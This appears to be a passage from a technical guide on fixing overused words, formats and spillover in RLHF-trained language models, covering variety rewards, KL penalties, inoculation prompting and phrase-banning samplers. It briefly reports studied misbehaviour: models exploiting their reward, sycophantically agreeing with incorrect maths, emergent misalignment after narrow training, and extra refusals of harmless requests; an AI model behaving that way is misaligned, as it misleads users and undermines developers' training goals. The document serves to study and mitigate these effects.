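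No single correction suits everyone when users disagree about format. Movva and colleagues used the Community Alignment dataset to learn each rater's preference between paragraphs and lists, while treating all other preferences as shared. With 16 conversations per rater, this improved predictions of raters' later choices by up to 1.1% in AUC. The gain is small, but personalizing format carries little risk, whereas personalizing political content could reinforce users' existing views.

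### Rewarding variety

To discourage a model from recommending the same solution every time, researchers have added a reward for answers that differ from the model's other answers to the same prompt. Correcting for length does not address this repetition.

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had the model write eight answers to each prompt and used a classifier to group those with the same meaning. They multiplied each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differed from it. In their example, two of four jokes make the same pun on "bug", so each of those two keeps only two thirds of its score. Because the two values are multiplied, a strange but useless answer still gets a low score.

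*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) rewards individual word choices instead. The model receives a bonus when it picks a token other than its first choice and a small helper network fails to predict the result. The bonus shrinks as the choice becomes familiar.

| Study and model | Measure of variety | Before | After ordinary training | With the variety reward |
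|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Answers with distinct meanings | 5.28 | 2.08 | 5.49 |
| Li and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B | Answers with distinct meanings | 2.95 | 2.31 | 4.26 |
| Sun and colleagues, Gemma 2B | Share of distinct word sequences | 0.404 | 0.213 | 0.284 |
| Sun and colleagues, Gemma 7B | Share of distinct word sequences | 0.358 | 0.118 | 0.136 |

Quality didn't fall on the researchers' own measures. Llama 3.1 8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, as judged by GPT-4o, was 31.9% before training, 48.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 55.2% with the variety reward. Sun and colleagues' method kept both Gemma models' reward scores at or above those from ordinary RLHF, but it regained only 37% of the variety the 2B model had lost and 8% for the 7B model. Li and colleagues started from released instruct models, so their method prevented further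 loss but didn't necessarily restore the variety that earlier post-training had removed.

Making answers more varied in meaning also doesn't fix an overused word, because answers that make different points can all use the word "crucial". Variety of meaning and variety of wording can change separately. In Li and colleagues' ordinary run on the 8B model, the number of distinct answers fell by more than half, while the share of distinct four-word sequences barely changed, from 93.9% to 92.8%.

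*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains Qwen3-8B to answer under six numbered roles and rewards each answer for its distance from the nearest of the other five. A model can earn this kind of reward by switching language or rambling, so only answers that clear a quality threshold receive it. The threshold is set from the original model's answers to the same prompt. Answers also lose points for excessive length, the wrong language and faulty format. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with about 18 before training.

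Those 40 shades appeared when the researchers supplied the roles. Without a role, the model is meant to behave as it normally would. This protects factual answers, but users who don't supply a role still get the usual default. For those users to benefit, a product would have to assign roles itself.

### Holding the model in place on other prompts

InstructGPT's developers faced an early version of the spillover problem. RLHF had made the model worse at some standard language tasks, so Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. Alongside the reward, the model earned credit for predicting that text well:

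γ · average over pretraining texts of log π_θ(text)

The coefficient γ sets the weight of the pretraining term. Mixing in pretraining data greatly reduced the performance losses without lowering the contractors' ratings, and it worked better than a larger KL penalty. These results measure skills, so they don't show whether the mix also limits changes in vocabulary. A model can predict web pages well and still use "crucial" in a chat, where the template signals a different kind of text.

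A more direct approach is to extend the KL penalty, which normally covers only the training prompts, to prompts outside the training set. The developer can subtract a further term:

β′ · average over prompts x′ in D′ of KL(π_θ(·|x′) ‖ π_ref(·|x′))

D′ is a set of other prompts that need no labels. In the three-prompt example, the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) were equally good on the gardening prompt. A penalty on the cooking prompt makes (0, 2) the best of the three, which leaves the word at 6.9% in gardening answers and 1% in cooking answers.

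However, the penalty only weakly limits changes in how often the model uses rare words. A rise from 1% to 2.7% gives a divergence of about 0.01, so with β′ = 0.1 it lowers the reward by only 0.001 points. The penalty also preserves the reference model's existing habits and limits good changes as well as bad ones. DPO on Reddit posts made summaries of news articles much better, and a strong penalty on news prompts would have limited that improvement.

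In the nearest experiment, Zhao and colleagues added a KL penalty to a run in which the model otherwise exploited its reward 41.8% to 54.7% of the time. The rate fell to 0.7% or less, even at the smallest weight they tried. Larger weights mainly reduced accuracy, which is a reason to start with a small one. The experiment tested reward exploitation, so it doesn't show how well a KL penalty would limit increases in a word's use.

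### Asking for the trait during training

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait, then removes it when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* by training GPT-4.1 on maths answers rewritten in capitalised Spanish. With ordinary SFT, the model learned to use both Spanish and capitals. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals.

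The prediction gap described earlier may explain why this works. Once the instruction has made Spanish words likely, the model has little left to learn from them. Tan and colleagues similarly argue that when a trait is already likely, training puts less pressure on the model to change its behavior under all prompts.

Inoculation prompting can greatly reduce even severe spillover. Training a model on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong inoculation prompt lowered the rate of emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion parameters.

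An instruction's wording matters a great deal. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, trained a model on answers that praised users for correct maths, and it learned to agree with incorrect maths too. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit. Their rule of thumb is to choose the instruction that most strongly brings out the unwanted trait in the model before this training. In four of five cases, how strongly an instruction did this correlated with its success at between 0.57 and 0.90. The rule can't help if no instruction brings out the trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that prompts asking for harmful traits often failed to produce them, perhaps because the model refused.

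A developer could apply the method to vocabulary by adding an instruction such as "Use the word 'crucial' often" to training prompts whose answers overuse it, but they would have to know about the habit first. Both 2025 papers tested only SFT. *Alex Mallen's Shortform* reports that Anthropic has found general inoculation prompts effective in reinforcement learning on a model's own answers, whereas SFT needs specific ones. This is encouraging for RLHF, but the report is second-hand and concerns misbehaviour, not word choice.

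Inoculation can fail in several ways. The model can still show the unwanted trait, and two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested became more likely to show it on request. Wanted traits can also become tied to the training prompt. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) shows that even a fixed, arbitrary prompt can keep what the model learns from appearing when the prompt is absent. Rephrasing the prompt from one example to the next sometimes recovered the wanted traits, but it often weakened the suppression of unwanted ones too. Inoculation can also remove a bad answer without teaching the model a good one. In *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, inoculated models rarely went on to correct the user's mistake.

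Dymkiewicz and colleagues improved on plain inoculation by changing how they trained on clean examples, the 5% that showed only the wanted trait. They repeated these until they made up a quarter of the training data and paired them with varied prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted trait. All the other examples kept the inoculation prompt. The unwanted trait appeared less under unrelated prompts than with plain inoculation, and the model kept more of the wanted trait, but it could still show the unwanted trait when asked. Mistakes in the clean set were damaging, so it is safer to leave out any doubtful example.

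In the goblin experiments, training under a persona prompt confined the habit to that prompt only if the model didn't already mention goblins by default. Inoculation may have the same limit when the SFT model already overuses a word, though Zhao and colleagues used persona prompts and didn't test an explicit request for goblins.

### Blocking words after training

The bluntest way to remove a word from a finished model is to forbid its first token. This has absurd side effects. If a model builds "catatonic" from "cat" and "atonic", banning it also bans every other word that starts with the token "cat". Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, wait until the whole phrase has appeared, go back to where it began, lower the probability of its first token and let the model try again. The new probability is

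p_new = p_old · 10^(−10s)

where s runs from 0 (no ban) to 1 (in effect a complete ban). With s = 0.2, the probability falls by a factor of 100. That is enough to keep "tapestry" out of most stories, but the word can still appear in an essay about tapestries, where no alternative comes close.

In tests on Gemma 3 12B, this sampler removed every listed phrase without lowering the quality of the writing. But it reduced output speed by 69% with a list of 1,000 phrases and by 96% with a list of 8,000. Most products would need far fewer than 8,000 phrases.

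Paech and colleagues also trained the model itself to suppress the listed phrases. Their method, FTPO, trains only on the point where a listed phrase would begin. It makes the phrase's first token less likely and several alternatives more likely, while keeping the rest of the vocabulary close to the original model. It stops widening the gap once the alternatives lead by a set margin. They compared FTPO with DPO on the same data, with these results for the list of 8,000.

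| Gemma 3 12B | Listed phrases removed | Writing quality | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 67.8 | 100 |
| DPO | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |
| FTPO | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |

Using ordinary DPO to remove a verbal habit may therefore do more harm than the habit did. The tests used creative writing, and GPT-5 judged the quality, so the results need repeating with human readers and other kinds of text.

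Adding an instruction takes almost no effort, but Paech and colleagues warn that telling a model to avoid certain words has limited effect and may even backfire by drawing attention to them. Wichers and colleagues found that a warning added only at test time consistently did worse than good inoculation prompts.

Bans and instructions don't change the model's weights, so the underlying preference for a word remains. Suppose that at some point in a sentence, a model has a 60% chance of writing "delve", a 30% chance of writing "explore" and a 10% chance of writing "examine". If "delve" is banned, the chance of "explore" rises to 75%. The rest of the sentence stays the same, and readers may soon tire of "explore". Paech and colleagues cite earlier research in which models replaced banned words with slightly different spellings or closely related words.

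FTPO changes the model's weights but not the reward or the preference data, so the next model trained on those can learn the habit again. Blocking is still the right first step when users are already complaining or when the developer has no access to the training, but the investigation should continue afterward.

### Choosing a remedy and checking it

The table is meant for an auditor who has already traced the change. If two causes are plausible, I would start with the one that is easier to test.

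| Symptom | First remedy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A word is more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones | Edit the word in some answers and keep the labels | The editing adds new favourite words |
| The reward model favours length, a format or a word in matched answers | Correct the reward and retrain | Overcorrection, especially with a small β |
| Raters consistently chose unsafe answers | Relabel the clearest cases | More refusals of harmless requests |
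| A habit spreads to prompts that training left out | Add such prompts, with answers that differ on the trait | The new labels bring habits of their own |
| The same, but no labels are available | Apply a KL penalty to those prompts | Useful improvements stop spreading too |
| Repeated answers cover the same few topics | Reward variety above a quality threshold | Answers differ only superficially |
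| Most SFT examples contain the habit | Use an inoculation prompt, with clean examples under varied prompts | Wanted traits become tied to the prompt |
| A released model has the habit and retraining must wait | Use a soft ban on the phrase | Substitutes, slower output |

To check whether a remedy worked, the auditor should repeat the original measurements, with the same settings and amount of text, on the training prompts, similar prompts and unrelated ones. If the word becomes less frequent only on the training prompts, the model may have learned to avoid it only there. If the product bans the word or instructs the model to avoid it, the auditor should also test without the ban or instruction to see whether the model's tendency to use the word has weakened.

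The last check is to count every word again, not just the one that prompted the complaint, because other words may have replaced it. If "crucial" falls from 50 uses per million words to 10 while "pivotal" rises from 5 to 40, their combined rate has only dropped from 55 to 50. The same can happen with format, when headings replace bold type, and with topics, when every answer that used to recommend solar power now recommends carbon capture.
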